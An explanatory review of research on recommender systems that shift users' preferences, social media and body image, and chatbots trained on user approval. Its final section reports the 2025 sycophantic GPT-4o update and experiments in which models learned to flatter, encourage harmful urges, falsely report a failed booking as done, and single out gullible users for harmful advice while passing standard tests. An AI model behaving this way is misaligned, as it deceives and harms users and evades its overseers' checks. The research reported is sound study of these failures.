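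They simulated it with political content and Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run payoff of each action by trial and error. The program consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations and then show them content that matched their new views. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook and other major platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning in their recommender systems, so such planning isn't purely hypothetical.

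*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how rewarding a system only for immediate engagement can fail as a safeguard. In the paper's simplest test, a program repeatedly chooses to "defect" or "cooperate". Defecting earns half a point more at once but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. A program that learns only from its immediate reward should therefore defect every time, and ordinary learning methods almost always did.

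Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often cooperated. Each copy still learned only from immediate rewards, but those that happened to cooperate tended to be doing better when the copies were compared, so they were kept. A company that tests several versions of its feed and keeps the one with the best user retention is selecting in a similar way. That could produce a feed that changes its users' tastes even if no version was designed to plan ahead, though the researchers didn't test this case.

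In a toy news recommender, population-based training made the system better at predicting clicks, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The simulation assumed that showing people a topic always increases their interest in it, so it can't show whether real users respond this way. The mix of users also changed, because people who disliked the recommendations used the service less. If people who aren't interested in looks leave a platform, for example, its average user can become more interested in looks without any individual changing.

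*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares short-sighted recommenders with ones that plan ahead. Each simulated user's tastes are represented by a point on a circle, and they tend to drift towards whatever the user expects the feed to offer. Users in some parts of the circle choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

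The researchers scored users' choices against three sets of tastes: those they had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They call the shifts in taste under random recommendations "natural" preference shifts.

| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By initial tastes | By "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
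| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but the content users ended up with had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted system also moved users' tastes in the same direction, but less, so planning can make a preference shift larger but isn't necessary for one.

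The penalty removed most of the problem but reduced the planning system's engagement by 30%. As expected, the penalised system did best in the last two columns, because the researchers had trained it on those scores. They had also chosen a setting in which changing users' tastes would increase engagement. They acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

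### Which version of the user should count?

A user whose preferences have changed may be glad of it, which makes it hard to say whether the change was bad. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) states the problem formally. It treats a person's preferences, θ, as part of the situation that an AI system can affect, with a transition rule

*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ)

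This gives the probability of each possible next situation *s* and set of preferences θ, given the current ones and the system's action *a*. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good under one set of preferences and bad under another.

Suppose, in the formula for comparison-based preferences, that a feed raises a woman's *b* from 0 to 0.5. She then leaves a job that pays 60, where her colleagues earn 80, for one that pays 55, where they earn 40. She is 5 worse off by her old preferences but 12.5 better off by her new ones, under which the old job was worth 60 − 0.5 × 20 = 50 and the new one is worth 55 + 0.5 × 15 = 62.5. If surveyed now, she would say that she was happy with the move.

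One cautious rule is to allow only what is at least as good as doing nothing by every version of the person's preferences. This would rule out the influence that led to the new job. But doing nothing always passes the test, and Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that in practice the rule would often recommend just that. They propose limiting the amount of influence instead. Let Δₜ be the distance between the preferences one would expect a person to have at time *t* with the system and those one would expect under some baseline. The system must then satisfy

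Σₜ Δₜ ≤ *B* and Δₜ ≤ δ at every *t*

where *B* is a budget for the total divergence and δ caps the divergence at any one time. Suppose that *b* would have stayed at 0.20 under the baseline, and that a feed raises it by 0.02 a month. The monthly gaps are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. With a budget of 0.25, the feed is within the limit after four months (0.20) and over it after five (0.30).

Because the rule adds up the gaps, even a tiny permanent change will exhaust the budget if the period is long enough. The rule also compares expected preferences, so it can miss large effects. If a feed is equally likely to raise the preference *b* by 0.3 or lower it by 0.3, the expected value stays the same and the rule counts this as no influence. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this.

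Choosing the baseline is harder. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations, but if creators have already filled the platform with physique clips, a random feed will be full of them too. A chronological feed depends on whom the user follows, and earlier recommendations have influenced that. Life without the app may be the most natural baseline, but researchers can't observe what the same person would have been like without it. They would have to estimate this from other people, such as a randomly chosen group that stays off the app.

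The baseline is also not always the better outcome. Suppose a teenager's *b* would have risen from 0.2 to 0.4 among competitive classmates, but a feed about hiking and music keeps it at 0.2. The rule counts this as a divergence of 0.2, the same as if the feed had pushed *b* up to 0.6. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline fails when a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction. They say the right comparison depends on the context, and for an educational system it might be a human tutor. Someone therefore has to judge which changes are improvements before the mathematics is useful.

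### A changed user or a better guess?

The theory predicts that a brief change in recommendations can have lasting effects. Luo and colleagues found such effects in a field experiment, though perhaps for a different reason. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for a week in spring 2022, the Chinese platform raised the scores of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. It did this for a random 10% of users, each of whom could get at most one boosted video. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

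The campaign backfired, increasing night-time use by 14.75% during the week and total use by 2.18%. In a week-by-week analysis, night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign, while the effect on total use had faded after the sixth.

Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that the campaign gave the system new information about its users. The platform had shown some people so little celebrity content that it couldn't estimate whether they liked it. The campaign provided that evidence, and the system updated its estimates and adjusted their feeds. The users' tastes might not have changed, though another explanation is that the videos gave people a taste for celebrities or for staying up late.

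Three findings fit this account. First, the mix of recommended videos stayed different after the campaign, and categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content tended to gain the most. Second, users played a larger proportion of the videos they got in almost every category, and the increase had no clear link to celebrity content, whereas a new taste for celebrities should have affected related categories most. Third, time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, didn't change.

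This evidence isn't conclusive, partly because the researchers didn't ask users what they wanted. The share of recommendations going to celebrity videos rose only 0.58% over the following eight weeks, while the share going to games rose 3.89%. A new habit of staying up could also have changed the mix, since people may watch different things at two in the morning. As the researchers expected, the estimated response was largest among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

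Whatever the cause, the campaign slightly increased how often people saw appearance videos. Over the next eight weeks, these videos rose from 1.98% to about 2.01% of recommendations. Because people were also using the app more, the number they saw each day rose by about 5%. A campaign about sleep could therefore expose a user to more upward comparison without changing how much she cares about comparison.

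Clicks alone can't show whether a user's interests have changed or the system's estimate of them has improved. In an example from Kasirzadeh and Evans, two students click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the photographs. The system has the same record for both, so it recommends an article on national politics to each of them. If Bob ignores it, the system revises its estimate of his interests, even though his interests haven't changed.

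A better experiment would give a random half of users a week of posts that invite comparison, then offer everyone the same set of videos, chosen without using anyone's history. If the first group picked more comparison content, the users themselves would have changed, because the system's guesses could not affect what was on offer. But they might only have become more familiar with such videos. Measuring *b* before and after, using choices outside the app about income or looks, would show whether they had come to care more about their relative position.

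Much of what looks like a recommender system's influence can be users' existing taste. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modelled the choices of two million Netflix users and checked the model against an experiment that varied the recommendations. They compared how likely a user is to watch a title recommended to her with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. The first user's greater existing interest in the title accounted for 51.3% of the difference. Another 41.9% came from the system's ability to find people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect, and only 6.8% came from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone.

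That last effect still matters, since a recommendation triples an average user's chance of watching. If the chance starts at 0.1%, it rises to 0.3%, while the chance for the user the system targeted would be roughly 3%. So if people whose feeds are full of perfect bodies care a lot about looks, much of the link may come from the system finding people who already cared. The Netflix study measured viewing, not whether recommendations changed anyone's tastes, and film choices may be a poor guide to how people choose short videos.

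Most experiments on attitudes have concerned politics, and they have found little effect. A 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram by Andrew Guess and others, cited by Milli and colleagues, found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. Experiments published by Liu and colleagues in 2025 found that YouTube-style recommendations had only small effects on attitudes. Milli and colleagues measured a drop in readers' opinion of their opponents right after each tweet, but these other results suggest that the drop may fade quickly.

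Leaving a platform altogether seems to have a larger effect. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election and became less polarised. Giving up Facebook also removes its news, friends and advertisements, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the ranking algorithm.

Political attitudes may also be harder to shift than concern with status or appearance. Most adults have held their political views for years and hear family and friends repeat them. Adolescents are unusually sensitive to their peers and to social approval, according to research that Kanwal and Tran review. Small effects on adults' politics are therefore weak evidence about how a feed affects a fifteen-year-old's concern with her appearance.

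## Do social media feeds increase social comparison and harm body image?

When a girl feels worse about her body after an hour on Instagram, the effect could have three causes. Time on the platform might harm her whatever she sees there, for instance by keeping her up late. The content might make her feel worse, as pictures of perfect bodies in a magazine would. Or the ranking might be responsible, if it shows her more of those pictures than she would otherwise have seen. Researchers can separate these causes by paying people to leave a platform, showing different posts to different people, or changing only how a platform chooses people's posts. Most of the evidence concerns platforms and content, and very little isolates the effect of ranking.

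### Ten minutes on Facebook, seven on Instagram

In *Social Comparisons on Social Media*, Fardouly, Diedrichs and colleagues (2015) had 112 women aged 17 to 25 at a British university spend ten minutes on their own Facebook account, the website of the fashion magazine Cosmopolitan, or a home craft website. The women thought the study was about memory. In a small pilot, more than 80% of the images on Facebook and the Cosmopolitan site contained people, compared with 7% on the craft site.

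Women who had used Facebook reported a worse mood than those who had read about crafts, although many mood ratings were missing and the analysis covered only about 70 women. The Facebook users were no less satisfied with their bodies. The researchers also asked each woman to name three things she would like to change about herself, and to rate from 1 to 5 how different she wanted each to be and how much it mattered. They multiplied the two ratings, so a woman who wanted much clearer skin (4) and cared a great deal (5) scored 20. Facebook raised scores for face, hair and skin only among women who often compare their looks with other people's. The fashion site raised scores for weight and shape, while Facebook had no clear effect on them.

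The result for frequent comparers fits the formula for comparison-based preferences, in which being around better-looking people harms those with a high *b* the most. But the researchers found this pattern in only one of the four outcomes they tested, so it could be due to chance.

Instagram, which consists mostly of pictures and videos, might have a stronger effect. In *Compared to Facebook, Instagram use causes more appearance comparison*, Engeln, Loach and colleagues (2020) tested this with a larger group, randomly assigning 308 undergraduate women to use Facebook, use Instagram or play a matching game for seven minutes. Instagram lowered body satisfaction, and the women who used it reported comparing their looks with others' more than the Facebook users did. They also recalled spending more time on images and videos of people, so the difference may come from the content rather than other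 features of the app.

In an experiment at York University in Canada with over 100 female undergraduates, some participants looked at the social media pages of someone they considered more attractive than themselves. Jennifer Mills, one of the researchers, says in *Social media makes us more critical of our own bodies, study shows* that these participants felt worse about their appearance afterwards, on average, even if they had felt bad about it before. This supports the idea that comparing oneself with more attractive people on social media can worsen body image, but not that ordinary scrolling leads people to make such comparisons.

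All three experiments measured feelings within minutes. A drop in body satisfaction might fade within hours, or many small drops might add up over years. The participants were also young women, most of whom had probably used social media for years, so a few more minutes may have affected them less than their first year on a platform did.

### When Facebook came to college

Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before opening to the public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this gradual spread as a natural experiment. They combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 American colleges with seventeen rounds of a national survey of students' health. In essence, they calculated

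effect = (change at colleges that got Facebook) − (change over the same period at colleges that did not)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of students with depression rose from 20% to 26% at a college that got Facebook and from 22% to 25% at one that didn't. The estimated effect of Facebook is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes national trends, and comparing changes rather than levels removes lasting differences between colleges. The method assumes that, without Facebook, depression would have changed by the same amount in both groups of colleges.

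Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to about 27%. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey round, who had used different lengths of access to Facebook. This comparison doesn't depend on colleges following parallel trends, and it also suggested that Facebook harmed mental health, with more harm after longer access.

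The researchers think unfavourable social comparison is the main reason. Facebook did more harm to students who lived off campus, and so missed much of campus social life, and to students with credit card debt. It also appeared to do more harm to overweight students, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and Facebook had no detectable effect on eating disorders. The study is therefore better evidence of comparison about money and social life than about looks.

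After Facebook arrived, students also thought their peers drank more, although their reports of their own drinking changed much less. Their beliefs about their peers' drinking did not become more accurate, and on one measure they became less accurate. This was presumably because people posted photographs of parties and not of evenings spent studying.

In the formula *u* = *x* + *b*(*x* − *m*), accurate comparison leaves average utility unchanged, because people above the average gain exactly what people below it lose. Exaggeration is different, because it raises the apparent *m* for everyone and so lowers average utility. Braghieri and colleagues make a related argument: if users saw through the flattering posts, about half of them should benefit from comparison, whereas if users take the posts at face value, more than half should suffer. (Accurate comparison can also lower the average if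 falling behind hurts more than getting ahead pleases.)

Facebook in 2004 had no feed ranked by an algorithm, so a platform can apparently harm its users without one. Braghieri and colleagues suspect that later changes, including ranking and smartphones, made comparison worse. They also note that people now see many strangers as well as their classmates, which could have weakened it.

### Paying people to leave

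*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on leaving social media, which took place before the 2020 American election. The researchers recruited adults who used Facebook or Instagram for at least 15 minutes a day. They offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Before and after, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the previous four weeks.

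| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state from leaving (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Where leaving would move the median user | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |

These effects are small compared with that of the average psychological intervention, such as a course of therapy or mindfulness, which improves well-being by 0.27 standard deviations according to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite. The Instagram result was also not statistically significant at the threshold they had set in advance, once they adjusted for the study's many other outcomes.

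For women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram had a larger effect of 0.111 standard deviations, enough to move the median woman to about the 54th percentile. No other group's estimate was half as large. Critics of Instagram worry most about this group, but Allcott and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and the differences between the four age and gender groups were not quite statistically significant.

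A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. If leaving Instagram improved a tenth of users by 0.4 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would be 0.04, about what the experiment found. The experiment can't distinguish this from a tiny improvement for everyone.

Data from participants' phones showed that people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. So the experiment mostly compared Instagram with other apps rather than with life offline. If people also compare themselves with others on those apps, the experiment understates the effect of social comparison. Because their friends stayed on Instagram, participants who left may also have felt excluded, which wouldn't happen if everyone left together.

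The survey had no questions about bodies or comparison, and the experiment excluded anyone under 18. It also excluded people who wouldn't give up the platform for $25 a week, and they may benefit from it most. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, though the independent academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text.

### Why correlations settle so little

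Many more studies test only whether people who use social media more are less happy. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, told Michigan Public (2021) that decades of large studies of young people and media, from radio onwards, had been "mostly null". Andrew Przybylski's studies at the Oxford Internet Institute also found little correlation between social media use and depression. Even a statistically significant correlation can explain very little. A correlation of 0.1 between use and unhappiness would account for only 1% of the variation in unhappiness.

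An effect may be strong even if the correlation is weak. If the people a platform harms most tend to quit, the remaining heavy users will look healthy. A stronger correlation could also overstate the effect, because unhappy people may turn to their phones for company. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard correlational methods to their own data, the results differed from their experimental results in unpredictable directions.

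Total time on a platform is also a crude measure of what someone does there. Cohen and colleagues (2017) suggest that time spent looking at attractive friends' photographs may affect body satisfaction more than the same time reading the news. The effects of a harmful activity and a pleasant one could then cancel out in the average. Przybylski himself complained that, without the companies' data, researchers "can't study the active ingredient".

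Studies that ask about particular moments give more direct evidence. Anglia Ruskin University's *Social media damages appearance satisfaction* describes a study in which people wore a wrist device for two weeks and used it to report how satisfied they were with their looks whenever they used social media. Satisfaction was lower when they engaged with posts, and the link was more than twice as strong for posts by people they knew as for posts by strangers such as celebrities. This fits Frank's view that people care most about how they rank among those around them. In another study, whose abstract beSpacific reposted, upward comparisons on social media went with worse moods and lower appearance satisfaction than upward comparisons in person.

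But the evidence on whose posts matter most is mixed. *Negative comparisons about one's appearance* (Fardouly and Vartanian, 2015) found that young women who used Facebook more were more worried about their bodies, and that unfavourable comparisons with distant peers and celebrities partly explained the link. In all these studies, the effect could also run the other way, since someone already feeling unattractive may pay more attention to people who look better.

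### What Meta's own researchers found

Meta can see what its users look at, so its internal research could in principle answer questions that outsiders can't. Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021) published the first detailed account of this research in The Wall Street Journal, in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*. One slide from 2019, when Meta was still called Facebook, read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In a 2020 presentation, the company's researchers concluded that social comparison was worse on Instagram than on its rivals, because TikTok centres on performance and Snapchat's filters keep attention on the face, while Instagram focuses on bodies and lifestyle. Boys were affected too, with 40% reporting negative social comparison.

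The "one in three" figure became famous, but the slide's headline was misleading. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), a reply by the company's head of research, explains that the figure referred only to girls who already had body image issues. If half of all girls had such issues, to take a hypothetical share, the figure for all girls would be one in six. According to Michigan Public, the widely reported finding that 30% of girls felt worse about their bodies was based on 150 respondents. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way.

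Raychoudhury also pointed out that the survey covered twelve problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness. For all of them except body image, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than worse. In notes added to the slides before releasing them as *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, Facebook cautioned that the research recorded people's perceptions and could not support causal claims. That caution is fair, but it applies to the eleven apparent benefits as much as to the apparent harm to body image.

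Some people seem to benefit. Wells and colleagues interviewed a student who uses a wheelchair and had felt on Instagram that she didn't look the way she was supposed to. She began following other disabled people, which gave her different people to compare herself with, including older disabled people enjoying life. Instagram's researchers also concluded that most teenagers could manage negative comparison and that the app's benefits could outweigh it.

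In March 2021, the researchers proposed showing users less celebrity content about fashion and beauty and more from close friends. If posts by people users know do more harm, as the Anglia Ruskin study suggests, this could backfire. Some colleagues also objected to the proposal. One executive wrote, "People use Instagram because it's a competition," and added that this was the fun part. If that opinion is right, removing comparison would also remove something that keeps people on the app.

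Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025) made public a later internal study of what individual teenagers saw. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then examined by hand a sample of what each had seen over three months. The "eating disorder adjacent" category covered posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, judged body types, or concerned disordered eating or negative body image.

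| Share of what they saw | 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies | The other 926 |
|---|---|---|
| "Eating disorder adjacent" posts | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

These figures are more informative than the 2021 slides, because the researchers looked at the posts instead of asking teenagers what had caused their feelings. But the figures fit several explanations. The posts may have made the teenagers feel worse. Teenagers who already felt bad may have searched for such posts or followed accounts that share them. Or they may have paused on the posts without wanting more of them, and the ranking system may have treated each pause as interest. In the last two cases, a cycle could also start in which teenagers who feel bad see more of these posts, which make them feel worse.

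Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish which came first, but Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She reasoned that most of what people see comes from the feed, not from searches. This makes it less likely that searching explains the whole gap, but people also choose whom to follow. A Meta spokesperson said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers saw.

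### What came out in the 2026 trials

Thousands of lawsuits allege that social media companies designed their platforms to be addictive and harmed young people's mental health. The companies deny this. The first case to reach a jury, in Los Angeles, concerned a 20-year-old woman named Kaley. Her lawyers said her addiction to social media began at age six and caused mental health and body image problems, according to ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026). In March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million in damages. Both companies said they would appeal.

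Such a verdict is a finding about one person, and it can be correct even if the average effect on users is close to zero. It also doesn't separate the effect of ranking from that of other features. Two other teenagers, one of whom said that Instagram and Facebook had caused her disordered eating, blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keep people on a platform regardless of what it shows them. *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression, Eating Disorders* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that Meta settled with both in October 2026.

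In August, a group of states took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland, accusing it of addicting children and misleading the public about safety. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified on the first day (*Ex-Meta staffer testifies daughter, 14, was prey on Instagram*, The Irish Times, 2026). A lawyer for the states later asked Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, whether employees had limited what he saw of the company's research to reduce his legal exposure. Mosseri said that if they had, it was "news to me" (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). He denied hiding anything from the public and said he had never encouraged his staff to bring him less information.

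Meta called the states' claims unsubstantiated and said the states had no proof that anyone was misled. It also said it had long protected its youngest users, according to Associated Press' *Meta defends its child safety efforts* (2026). That month, it settled with nearly every state. A settlement is not a finding of fact, so neither this one nor those with the two teenagers establishes whether the allegations were true.

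Other court documents affect how much weight Meta's research deserves. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that the company set an internal goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to declining mental health, and that it rebuffed internal efforts to study the effects on teenagers. Neither claim is evidence that Haidt is right, but if Meta did rebuff those efforts, gaps in its research are poor evidence that its products are harmless.

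### Does the ranking add anything?

A ranking algorithm affects body image mainly by changing what a user sees. As a rough approximation,

effect of ranking = Σₖ (extra posts of kind *k* that the ranking shows) × (effect of one such post)

A ranked feed can show a teenager more or fewer physique clips than a chronological feed would, because each clip the ranking adds displaces another post. Suppose she sees 200 posts a day. At the rates in Meta's study, about 21 of them would be "eating disorder adjacent" if she often felt bad about her body, and about 7 if she didn't. If she follows the same accounts as other teenagers and only the ranking differs, the ranking added all 14 of the additional posts. If she follows many fitness models, a chronological feed might show her just as many of these posts, and the ranking would have added none. Meta's study doesn't show which case is closer to the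 truth, because it compared different teenagers rather than ranked and unranked feeds for the same teenager.

In March 2020, Instagram's researchers warned that the Explore page, where an algorithm picks posts from accounts the user may not follow, could lead people deep into harmful content. One 19-year-old told Wells and colleagues that after she searched for workouts, the page filled with weight-loss tips and "ideal" bodies. *Dangerous by Design*, a report by the Tech Transparency Project, which campaigns for stricter control of technology companies, found that Instagram recommended accounts full of pictures of underweight women to users who had shown an interest in getting thin. These observations show that recommendations can follow an interest in thinness, but not how often this happens to ordinary users or how it affects them.

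The second factor, the effect of one post, is also uncertain. The short experiments suggest that looking at attractive people can make some women feel worse, but they measured the effect of a whole website or a deliberately chosen person, not of a single post. Even a reliable figure for one post might not apply to the twentieth. The twentieth could have less effect because the viewer is used to such posts, or more because such posts have come to seem normal.

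None of the experiments described here varied the ranking and then measured body image. Braghieri and colleagues studied a platform without a ranked feed, and Allcott and colleagues removed the platform's content and ranking together. Such a test is feasible, because experiments in 2023 changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram. They found no significant effect on political hostility. Researchers could randomly assign some users a feed that draws on the same pool of posts but orders them without regard to predicted engagement, then ask all participants about comparison and body satisfaction over several months.

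The researchers would also have to record how long people stayed. Users might find the unranked feed dull and leave sooner, so any improvement could come from spending less time on the platform. To separate the effect of time from the effect of the posts, the researchers could give a third group the ordinary ranked feed but stop it each day after about as many posts as the unranked group sees. If people with the unranked feed still felt better about their bodies than this third group, the choice of posts would be the likely reason.

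## What does a chatbot learn when it is trained on its users' approval?

A social media feed usually chooses among posts that already exist, but a chatbot writes each reply for the person using it. If its developer trains it on users' reactions, it can learn to say whatever those users reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons companies might train on user feedback. Users rate replies for free, while companies have to pay professional raters. Users' ratings also help a company fit replies to individual tastes, and satisfied users tend to use a product more.

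What a chatbot learns depends on which signal it is trained on. A thumbs-up rewards a reply that the user likes at that moment. Conversation length rewards any reply that makes the user write again, even to complain, and penalises one that solves the problem and lets the user leave. Return visits are closer to what a company wants, but they come too late to show which reply caused them.

### Longer conversations at Chai

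*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case at Chai, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They wanted users to keep coming back, but measuring that takes weeks, so they trained a second network to predict how users would react to a single reply. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it. Other versions used star ratings, or whether the user had asked for a different reply.

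The chatbot drafted several replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. The researchers didn't retrain the chatbot on these predictions, but choosing among drafts can still greatly change what users see. Suppose one draft in ten is flattering and the predictor always scores flattering drafts highest. With four drafts per turn, users would see flattery 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time instead of 10%.

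In live tests, the predictor lengthened conversations by up to 70%. It also raised retention by more than 30% compared with the same chatbot without it, in tests on groups of at least 10,000 new users. Irvine and colleagues take longer conversations as a sign that people enjoy them. The retention result gives this some support, but people also return to products they find hard to stop using, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Neither measure shows what kind of reply kept people talking.

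*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes live tests of models tuned to win more "Love" reactions from users. One version raised the rate of these reactions by 28%, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. But the rise was only 0.028 percentage points, which implies a starting rate of about 0.1%. Because these reactions are rare, the users who give them may not be typical.

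### The update that flattered everyone

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

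For example, suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.7. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.58 to 0.54. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.58 to 0.56. Training can then turn this small advantage in reward into a large change in behaviour, as in the earlier calculation with raters who mildly preferred flattery.

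How much the ratings contributed is uncertain, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Retraining the model with the other changes but without the ratings would give a clearer answer.

OpenAI's review missed the problem partly because it relied on approval too, and users' approval won't reveal the fault in a model that has learned to please them. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response.

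In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help if people grow tired of flattery, but it might not if they come to depend on it. In the simulations described earlier, recommender systems that planned further ahead gained more by changing users' tastes.

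OpenAI's incentives changed in 2026, when it began showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the ads help pay for free and low-cost access, and people can avoid them by buying a more expensive plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier called ads a "last resort". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that the company has since started charging advertisers for clicks, which ties its revenue more closely to what users do. In *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model trained to earn advertising revenue.

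Selling ads gives a company a reason to train for engagement, but doesn't prove that it does so. OpenAI also has reasons to avoid another embarrassment over flattery. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, describes a growing effort at OpenAI to make ChatGPT disagree with users when they are wrong. Its examples of sycophancy include a model reinforcing someone's opinion of themselves without good reason.

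### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when users' approval is the main thing a model learns from. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had safety training and rarely gave harmful answers. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by another language model, who rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to give more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the others. They kept repeating these rounds until the model's ratings stopped rising.

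They did this in four settings, using 128,000 different opening situations in total.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | To encourage the urge, sometimes with advice on acting on it |
| Help with a booking, using a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
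| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A conversation in which they tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate.

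In these tests, all users rewarded harmful replies. That is unrealistic for people discussing personal problems, many of whom would value a difficult truth. The researchers therefore repeated the test on personal problems with only a small share of users rewarding the chatbot for encouraging their harmful urges. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give those users harmful replies and almost everyone else suitable advice.

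Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of good advice and two approve only of bad advice. A model that always gives good advice gets 98 approvals, and one that always gives bad advice gets two. A model that can tell the users apart gets all 100 by giving those two users bad advice, which harms them.

This behaviour is hard to detect. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were not written in the voices of the users who rewarded harm. The countermeasures the researchers tried had limited success, and some led to subtler manipulation.

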